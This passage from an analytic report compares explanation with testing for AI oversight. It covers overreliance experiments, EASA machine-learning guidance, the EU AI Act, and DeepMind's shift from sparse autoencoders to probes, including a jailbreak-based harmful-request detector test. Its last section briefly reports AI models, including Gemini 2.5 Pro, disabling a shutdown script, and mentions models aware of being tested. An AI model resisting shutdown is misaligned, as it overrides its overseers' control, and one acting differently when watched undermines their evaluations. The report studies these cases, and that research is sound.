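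The researchers had designed the odd apartments after seeing from the model's weights how much bathrooms added to its price estimates. Transparency helped them find the flaw because they were looking for one, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together in earlier studies that seemed to favour explanations. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the AI would therefore have raised their score, whether or not it helped them understand.

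Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. When the words that had most influenced the AI were highlighted, people were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

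The overall figures hid changes like those in the invented example. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people easily saw its mistakes and learned to be careful.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested ways to make people think about an AI's suggestions. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The results below are for identifying the ingredient and cover the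 199 participants whom the researchers kept in the analysis.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and a step that prompts thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who had no AI did about six times as well as people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The extra steps narrowed this gap but did not improve results overall. Judging by the averages, people who had to think first did slightly worse when the AI was right. They had become more sceptical of the AI in general, and only partly better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

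Every participant who had help from the AI also had access to an explanation, so the experiment shows that an explanation was not enough to prevent overreliance, but not how much of the overreliance was due to explanations. When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The improvement was concentrated among people who enjoy demanding mental work, so such steps might do little for some of the staff at a hospital or bank that adopted them.

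### What the wider evidence adds

Three experiments could be unrepresentative, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects in standard deviations to put different tasks on a common scale. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference.

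This is the broadest evidence against relying on explanations, but it doesn't prove that they have no effect. Results varied enormously between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that explanations may work with some kinds of AI and not others, but they didn't have enough studies to test this. An average near zero could also hide the pattern that Bansal and colleagues found, in which explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong.

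The relative ability of the person and the AI made much more difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same interface and on which the AI was right 73% of the time. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. When identifying birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. People who know a subject well seem to be better at judging when to overrule the AI.

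That is discouraging for oversight, because more tasks come to resemble the hotel reviews as AI systems improve. Human oversight may still be needed when the AI is more accurate on average, either because the law requires it, as it sometimes does in Europe and elsewhere, or because a person is there to prevent rare disasters that hardly affect the average. But an overseer who is worse at the task than the AI needs some other way to recognise its errors, and in these experiments explanations have seldom provided one.

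More recent studies often measure how demanding people find the work. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with a program that suggests which settings to try next. Those given explanations in the form of rules rated the mental demand at 59 out of 100, down from 64 before they had explanations, and rated their own performance more highly. Practice may account for part of the change, and easier work does not necessarily mean better oversight. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who found the task more demanding were better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

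Language models make the problem more pressing because they can produce a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. For the law questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote a short argument for each possible answer by hand, so the AI's wrong answers came with plausible reasons. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with these arguments than when they saw only the AI's confidence. The 2026 experiment *To Believe or Not To Believe* had a similar result with explanations written by a language model.

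### Other ways to improve oversight

An organisation that wants better oversight could spend its money on the interface, staff training, more time for each case or a second reader. Some interface changes cost very little, such as hiding the AI's answer until someone clicks to see it. This may work about as well as a forced wait, because the three ways of prompting thought in *To Trust or to Think* did not differ significantly, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. A forced wait would also take more staff time, since a 30-second delay on each of 200 cases a day adds up to 100 minutes.

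The warning about unusual apartments was also effective, and it helped the person in charge more than the explanation did. But the researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual. A real system would need a second model to detect cases unlike those in the training data, and building and testing that model is reliability engineering.

There is less evidence on training. Before the first apartment experiment, all participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual prices, yet many still accepted the model's price for the unusual apartment. Practice on cases where the model fails might help more. The Oregon State team in the XAI programme compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best. It then had people assess the AI using a structured procedure modelled on military after-action reviews. People who followed this procedure found more of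 the flaws in the AI's reasoning and raised fewer false alarms than people who did not.

Adding a second reader costs more, and is probably a poor use of money if that reader starts by looking at the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* found that when the AI was wrong, 8% of people who saw its answer with an explanation were right, compared with 49% of those who had no AI. If two people both see the AI's answer in such cases and make mistakes independently, at least one of them will be right roughly 15% of the time. If the second person works without the AI, that rises to roughly 53%. Real readers find the same cases difficult, so the true figures would be lower, and someone would still have to settle disagreements.

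Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. Only 3 of the experiments in their analysis gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average result was positive (0.22) but too uncertain to rely on. Researchers had studied explanations much more and found little benefit on average. This looks like too much investment in one question, although it doesn't prove that anyone would have run the other experiments instead. None of the experiments described here made the comparison a manager with a fixed budget would need, between an explanation and an alternative that cost the same.

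### When explanations make checking cheaper

Supporters of explainability can reply that these experiments mostly tested bad explanations. This reply has some merit, since researchers often publish explanation methods without testing them on people, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory found in a literature review. Some explanations are also too long. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of software for breast cancer care, concludes that clear and relevant explanations can reduce mental effort, while overly complex ones add to it. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw a calculation with eight factors did worse than those who saw one with two.

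But poor quality alone doesn't seem to explain these failures. Bansal and colleagues replaced the AI's highlighted words with words a person had chosen, and accuracy did not improve significantly. The apartment model's explanation was its own calculation, so it could not have been more faithful. A more promising version of the reply is that explanations fail when they don't make the AI's answer easier to check.

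Suppose that checking an answer costs c, that the person thinks the AI has a probability p of being wrong, and that an undetected error costs L. Checking is worthwhile when

c < p × L

If checking an AI's answer takes $2 worth of time and an error costs $50, a person should check whenever the chance of an error is above 4%. An explanation that merely sounds convincing might lower the person's estimate of that chance from 5% to 3%, and they would stop checking even though the AI was no more accurate. If the explanation also halved the cost of a check to $1, the threshold would fall to 2%, and the person would keep checking.

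This would explain much of the evidence. Participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted words could save them little work. The law questions took about a minute, so there was more time to save, but a short argument for the AI's answer didn't show whether a different answer was better. The earlier experiments that *Trusting the Tool* cites also fit, because explanations helped in them when checking was easy.

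On this account, an organisation should pay for explanations that point to something people can verify. If a maintenance assistant gives an outdated procedure but names the manual and edition it came from, a technician can spot the problem within seconds. A paragraph explaining why the repair makes sense would be more likely to persuade the technician to go ahead.

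## European rules: explanation as one duty among several in aviation and the AI Act

Organisations can choose to pay only for explanations that make checking easier, unless the law requires something else. The European Union is adding such requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, is writing rules for machine learning in aviation, and the AI Act of 2024 covers uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Both require explanation as well as testing and human oversight, and neither allows an explanation to replace evidence that a system works. It is unclear whether the duty to explain takes effort away from testing in practice, because most of the rules do not apply yet and hardly anyone has measured what companies spend on complying.

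### EASA's framework

Engineers can trace each part of a conventional aviation program back to a written requirement, but they can't do this with a neural network. In March 2024 EASA published the second issue of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which sets out the evidence a company would need instead.

The framework has four building blocks. Every application needs a full trustworthiness analysis, in which the company describes what the system is for and assesses its safety, security and ethical effects. AI assurance covers how the company builds and tests the model. It includes learning assurance, which replaces the tracing of code to requirements, and explanations for engineers and investigators. Human factors covers the people who use the system and the explanations they see. Safety risk mitigation addresses the risk that remains because nobody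 can fully explain the model's inner workings.

Explainability was once a separate block of EASA's framework. EASA later divided it between assurance and human factors, because engineers and pilots need different explanations. Under the framework, explanation and testing complement each other, but safeguards can partly replace explanation. A company that cannot explain a model well enough may be able to compensate by limiting the risk in other ways.

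None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications that it presents as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal is the first of two stages, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), and was open for public comment for three months. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which also covers more highly automated systems and techniques such as reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. An EASA (2026) paper for a conference that September still described both documents as proposals.

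### Learning assurance, step by step

In learning assurance, the company first states what the model must do, how well, and under what conditions. For a camera system, the conditions might include brightness, weather, and blur from vibration. EASA calls this range of conditions the operational design domain, and the evidence for the model's performance holds only inside it.

The company then collects, labels and prepares data from across the domain, which EASA says takes a very significant part of the effort. One way to look for gaps is to divide each condition into ranges and count the examples in every combination. A hypothetical system with six conditions, each divided into five ranges, would have 15,625 combinations. A million images would give an average of 64 per combination, but there might be none of a wet runway in fog at dusk. The company also splits the data into one set to train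 the model, one to compare versions of it, and one for the final test. In safety-related systems, the final test set must not share any data points with the other two.

Before training, the company sets requirements for the model, including how explainable it should be. EASA lets companies choose a simpler model with larger systematic errors, partly because simpler models are easier to explain, but the model must still meet the accuracy requirement. This makes it a smaller concession than the pneumonia team made when it rejected its most accurate model. EASA does not yet accept models that keep learning in service.

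After training, the company measures the model's performance on the final test set. It checks that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't change the output much. It tests the model in difficult conditions, on inputs from outside the domain, and on inputs designed to fool it. It then converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and repeats the main tests there, because conversion can change its behaviour. Finally, it checks that the tests covered every requirement and that the data covered the whole domain.

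The concept paper sets 48 numbered objectives for the core learning assurance process and 19 for explainability. Eight of the 19 concern confidence levels, monitoring and data recording, which are closer to reliability engineering, so 11 are about explanations in the ordinary sense. These counts give only a rough idea of the balance, because objectives differ greatly in how much work they take, but explanation is clearly the smaller part.

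EASA also puts learning assurance first in its reasoning, writing that without confidence in a model's performance, "AI explainability is impractical". An explanation of a system's answer is of little use if nobody knows how often its answers are right. However, EASA accepts that learning assurance may not reveal enough about the inside of a complex network, so it wants explanation methods to help engineers find remaining bias and rule out unintended behaviour.

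### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need detailed explanations at every level of automation, while the explanations users need depend on how much the system does by itself.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with better information | A display that points out nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing rules |
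| 1B | The person, with the AI's suggestions | An assistant that proposes where to divert | Enough to judge the suggestion |
| 2A | The AI does set tasks under the person's oversight | Automatic preparation for landing | Enough to work alongside it |
| 2B | The person and the AI share tasks flexibly | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | The AI, though the person can step in | One person managing several drones | Enough to know when to override it |
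| 3B | The AI alone | A fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

More automation therefore doesn't always mean more explanation. A fully autonomous aircraft would need extremely thorough testing but no explanations for a pilot.

Users also need explanations at the right time. If a system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants it to inform the crew beforehand, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the crew may have no use for an explanation until afterwards. EASA also counts what pilots learn in training as a kind of explanation, since it helps them interpret the system's behaviour without reading anything in the cockpit.

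EASA doesn't assume that a good explanation increases trust, since one that warns of a malfunction should reduce it. But EASA also suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations, which seems risky. In *To Trust or to Think*, people handled the AI's errors best with the designs they trusted least.

### The safety case for a landing system

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean worked through an example of landing guidance in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020). A camera on an aircraft photographs the view ahead, and a neural network estimates whether the picture contains a runway and where the runway's four corners are. Other software tracks the corners from frame to frame to guide the landing.

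Suppose that the network misplaces the corners in 2% of test images. A certifier needs to know how far the error rate in service could be from the rate during development. This difference is the generalisation gap, G, and learning theory sets upper limits on it. EASA gives this one:

G < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training images, d measures how flexible the chosen type of model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. If d is one million, which is low for a modern network, the company would need about 124 billion training images to guarantee a gap of less than one percentage point. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

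The company could instead use a large, separate test set, for which the model's flexibility doesn't matter. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, about 38,000 independent test images would keep the gap below one point, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. Successive frames from the same landing look almost identical and don't count as independent, so the company would need images from a great many landings.

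Even then, an error rate of 2% per image is far too high for a system that pilots rely on to land, so the safety case also has to rely on other protections. These could include tracking software that rejects sudden jumps in the runway position, a monitor that warns when conditions are outside the tested domain, and a pilot who can take over. EASA also limits the risk by initially refusing machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels, which broadly cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

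Explanation plays a smaller part here. A saliency map, or heat map, might show that the network was using a road beside the runway to locate it. If every airport in the test set had such a road, the error rate would not reveal the problem. From the map, engineers could learn which images they still needed, but not how often the system would fail. EASA lists saliency maps among its possible methods and describes the list as illustrative for now.

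### Four articles of the AI Act

The AI Act applies to aviation mostly indirectly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Under this regulation, future aviation rules must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems where AI is a safety component. Many other high-risk systems fall directly under the Act.

| Article | What it requires | Who it is for | Applies from |
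|---|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Outputs that the organisation using the system can interpret, and instructions that state its purpose, accuracy and known risks | The organisation using the system | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, guard against overreliance, and override or stop it | The people overseeing the system | The same dates |
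| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Appropriate accuracy, and resistance to errors and attacks, throughout the system's life | Everyone the system affects | The same dates |
| 86, right to an explanation | A clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | The person the decision affects | Formally 2 August 2026 |

Article 13 doesn't require developers to use a post-hoc explanation method. The instructions must cover a system's ability to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable", so a developer might argue that clear outputs, confidence levels and error rates are enough. The technical standards that should settle such questions are late.

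Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret outputs correctly, and explanation tools are one possible aid. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This resembles adding an independent second reader, although the article doesn't require the second person to work without seeing the AI's answer.

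Article 15 covers backup systems and protection against tampering with training data. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy, which would be difficult in a law that applies to both exam marking and medical scans.

A developer has to meet all of Articles 13, 14 and 15, so a system with excellent explanations but poor accuracy would still be unlawful. The work overlaps, though, because accuracy figures from the Article 15 tests also belong in the instructions that Article 13 requires, and overseers need them to do their job under Article 14. Article 86 applies to the organisation that makes the decision, such as a bank or employer, so its cost need not come out of the developer's testing budget.

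The Omnibus postponed Articles 13 to 15 because standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether anyone can use that right before then. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

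### The credit score ruling

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already entitles people affected by a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR is the EU's main privacy law. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in the case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that they were not creditworthy. The person asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute over how much Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to reveal reached the court.

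The court ruled that the company must explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the person's data. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot rule out access in advance for all such cases.

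A company can give this kind of explanation by changing one input at a time and running the model again, much as a tester would in a behavioural evaluation. It doesn't need to study the model's internals. The extra cost may therefore be small if the company already has software for testing the model.

But the explanation reveals little about reliability. Suppose the person learns that an extra €300 of monthly income would have changed the result. They can then check whether the company had their income right and contest the decision if it didn't, but they still don't know whether income predicts unpaid phone bills. To find out, the company would have to compare its scores with later payment records, which is ordinary validation.

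### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate of the AI Act's costs predates the Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, written for the European Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of the draft requirements for one high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop.

| Requirement | Estimated cost | Share |
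|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | 37% |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | 27% |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | 15% |
| Providing information | €3,627 | 12% |
| Training data | €2,763 | 9% |
| Total | €29,277 | 100% |

Providing information, the category closest to explanation, costs about a third as much as accuracy and robustness. The study also estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. For a small company with a single product, that is more than fifty times the cost of providing information. If the Act takes money away from testing in such companies, general administration is more likely to be the cause than explanation, although a good quality management system should also make testing more thorough.

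These figures are forecasts. The information category includes instructions for use as well as explanations, and some spending on explanation could be counted under human oversight. The estimates leave out any loss of accuracy from choosing a model that is easier to explain.

Later evidence adds little about how the costs divide among the duties. In the Omnibus, the European Union concedes that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", but blames late standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The EU also simplified documentation duties for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the duties on transparency, oversight and accuracy together, so it gave companies no particular reason to move effort from one to another.

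There seem to be no published figures on how companies divide their compliance work between explanation, oversight and testing, either in aviation or under the AI Act. Without them, nobody can show whether European rules have caused crowding out.

Researchers have measured how other laws changed companies' behaviour. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used a cloud computing provider's records to compare European and American companies before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. European companies reduced the data they stored by 26% relative to similar American ones. The study did not look at explanation or safety, but it had records of what companies did and a comparison group, and research on the AI Act has neither.

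Researchers could compare developers who fall under the AI Act's two different starting dates. For eight months from December 2027, the rules will cover systems for hiring and credit but not AI in medical devices. If developers of hiring and credit systems moved staff from testing to explanation and medical device makers did not, that would be some evidence that explanation work displaces testing. The comparison would be imperfect because companies prepare early and medical device makers already face other rules. Researchers would also need to start collecting staff time records soon, to have data from before the rules take effect.

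### When oversight makes a flawed system acceptable

A legal duty can also displace reliability work without diverting any funding, if it gives organisations an excuse not to fix a system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) makes this criticism after surveying 41 policies that require human oversight. Many let governments use a controversial algorithm as long as a person reviews its recommendations or makes the final decision. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do this well, citing evidence similar to the experiments on overreliance.

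If Green is right, the policies create false assurance. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because an official makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the official may take the blame instead of the agency or the company that sold the algorithm. Explanations could make this worse by giving the impression that the official knows why the algorithm made its recommendation. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their plan for oversight works, before the public reviews the proposal.

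Defenders of the AI Act can reply that oversight does not excuse an inaccurate system, which would still breach Article 15. The Act also explicitly warns about overreliance and requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers are often unreliable but thinks institutions can plan for this. Democracies don't simply trust their officials either, but make them justify their decisions and submit to review.

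This reply depends on someone checking compliance, but most developers of systems for uses such as hiring and credit will assess their own. The word "appropriate" is also open to interpretation. A company with a mediocre system could say that its accuracy is appropriate because a person reviews every output, which is what Green fears.

Aviation is better protected because a company needs approval before its system can fly. EASA writes that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and advises authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is close to the evidence Green wants. Companies covered by the AI Act could produce similar evidence by giving their overseers cases that include known errors and counting how many of the errors they catch with and without the explanations.

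## Google DeepMind's decision to cut back sparse autoencoder research

Few companies publish how they divide their work between explanation and testing, but the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has publicly explained why it changed its priorities. In 2024 the team spent much of its time on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then a very popular tool for identifying the concepts inside a language model. In March 2025 it gave this research lower priority, after SAEs did worse than a much simpler tool, the linear probe, at recognising harmful requests. Some members have since helped develop probes that guard Gemini, Google's main language model, against misuse. Critics think the team judged interpretability by the wrong standard.

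### How the two tools work

A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. A single number in the list rarely has a single meaning, because models seem to represent far more concepts than the list has numbers. Many researchers think a concept corresponds instead to a direction, which is a particular combination of all the numbers.

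An SAE is a small network that searches for such directions without anyone specifying the concepts in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it in two steps. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, with one entry for each "feature", and a decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. In Google's SAEs, the function σ sets a feature to zero unless it passes a threshold. Each row of W₂ is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

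‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, and ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features. Activating one more feature is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild x from thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. The SAEs in the studies below activate only about ten to somewhat over a hundred features at a time, out of as many as a million. People or another language model then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

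A linear probe starts from a concept that somebody has already chosen, such as harmful intent, and a set of labelled examples. It computes a probability

p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

where the sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. If the probe gives a harmful request a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1, but if it gives 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. Probes are also very small. For Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 3,584 activations per word or piece of a word, a probe has 3,585 adjustable numbers, while an SAE with 131,000 features has nearly a billion.

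### The harmful-intent test

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's features against the right answer. The DeepMind team instead tested whether SAEs were useful for another task, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported the outcome in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks*. They chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B because it could be scored objectively, mattered to people outside interpretability and might favour SAEs.

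The researchers hoped SAEs would outperform probes on unfamiliar data. They did not expect this on familiar data, since that is what a probe is trained for. A probe can use any pattern in the activations, including ones that separate the training examples only by accident. A detector limited to a few SAE features might have to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, and would then keep working when the requests changed.

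The training set had 4,046 examples. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a collection for testing safeguards, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks, text meant to defeat a model's safety training, to some of the harmful requests. It also reworded some harmful-looking requests to make them innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that were not in the training set.

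The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC (the measure used for the pneumonia models) of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A detector based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. Detectors with about 20 features fit these examples and handled new ones of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, where the team had expected them to do better.

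The team suspected that its SAEs' training data had included too few conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations instead of the activations themselves. With the original SAEs, this reduced performance by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The SAEs had evidently discarded information that the probes needed mainly for unfamiliar data.

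Smith and colleagues offered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have missed some of the relevant ones. SAEs may also have features for accidental patterns, and limiting the number of features would not exclude those patterns. The team was no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a probe.

A reader of the post objected that the test was unfair because an SAE detector works from an incomplete copy of the information a probe receives. The reader also argued that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from people's, and that researchers who want to predict the model's behaviour should care about the model's concept. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs for studying models, but it does not help someone who has to block harmful requests.

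The SAEs did help the team find problems in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two training sets responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before making the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE too.

### Further tests of detection and steering

One task on one model would be weak grounds for changing a research programme, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE detectors on 113 datasets. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The study was not fully independent of DeepMind, because two of its five authors were Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team.

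They imagined a researcher who already has five standard methods and asked whether adding SAEs would help. For each task, the researcher chooses the method that does best on validation data, then measures its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an SAE detector for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would be slightly lower than with the five standard methods alone.

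Kantamneni and colleagues then tested SAEs with poorer data, where a good set of concepts should help most. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and randomly corrupted up to half the training labels. On average, SAEs brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language, SAE detectors often did worse than a standard probe. One detector for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one that responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for living rooms raised the detector's AUC on the changed data by 0.024.

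*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, also tested steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of some direction to its activations. A simple way to find the direction, called difference in means, is to take the average activations for texts that contain a concept and subtract the average for texts that don't. The researchers compared methods on 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma. For steering, a language model judged whether the answers contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the researchers combined these scores into one from 0 to 2.

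| Method | Detecting a concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | **0.894** |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | **0.942** | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Much of the SAEs' weakness at detecting concepts came from bad feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the right feature, SAEs did nearly as well as the probes, though hardly better than a method that only counts words. SAEs were better than linear probes at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well may not be good for changing behaviour.

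Jørgensen and Hansen have since revised the steering result. They matched SAE features to the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. With these better labels, several sets of features steered about as well as LoRA had in the Stanford test, although prompting still worked better. The comparison somewhat favors SAEs because they kept only the features that best matched a tag. They also describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and doubt that it is useful in products. Their result makes SAEs look better as a research tool but doesn't reverse the finding about detection.

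### Why the team moved its effort

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results were disheartening but would not alone have made them change direction. The accumulation of negative results persuaded them, including those on probing and steering and another on removing dangerous knowledge from models. They argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find realistic tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods.

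The argument depends on how much people had expected from SAEs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of SAE research has a 10% chance of transforming the field, which would be worth 100 units, and is otherwise worth 5. Its expected value is 14.5. If the chance of transformation falls to 1%, the expected value falls to about 6. A team with another project worth 8 should then switch, even though SAEs are as useful for everyday purposes as before. Smith and colleagues reasoned similarly. They thought the large investment in SAEs had made most sense when SAEs might transform interpretability, and speculated that the field was now "somewhat over invested".

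They did not call for SAE research to stop. They still expected SAEs to help with puzzling failures, and wanted researchers to work on the tool's basic limitations instead of small improvements in reconstruction. Similarly, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, by some of the researchers behind the 113-dataset study, says that a future form of SAE might prove useful even if current ones are not. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its 2024 collection of SAEs.

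The team's published reasoning is about over-investment, but it includes no figures for staff, computing power or money, so it does not show how much effort moved. In the March post, the team also named other kinds of interpretability as its next projects, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. At that point, the team was replacing one kind of interpretability research with others, and other safety work had not obviously gained.

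### Proxy tasks and simple methods

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the DeepMind team made this lesson a general policy. The team had once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but now it would choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. It would measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which researchers can attempt with today's models and which stand in for a more distant goal. For example, if the goal is to discover hidden aims in future systems, a proxy task might be to discover an aim that other researchers have planted in a current model.

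The team blamed its slow progress in 2024 on the lack of such tasks. It had tried to improve the balance between reconstruction error and the number of active features, without knowing what error would be low enough. Later evidence suggests that this balance was a poor measure of progress. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading types of SAE found only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

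Under the policy, researchers should also try the simplest methods first. The DeepMind team had investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team began by reading the model's chain of thought rather than studying its internals. The model appeared to be confused by instructions both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, later found that some OpenAI coding models still resisted occasionally after the same clarification.

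Finally, the team advised interpretability researchers to work where they have a comparative advantage, even if the result does not look like interpretability. These researchers know how to read and alter a model's activations and how to test competing explanations of its behaviour. The team's favourite example is Anthropic's use of a simple steering vector to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. The team calls such work "model internals" because it uses what happens inside a model without necessarily explaining it.

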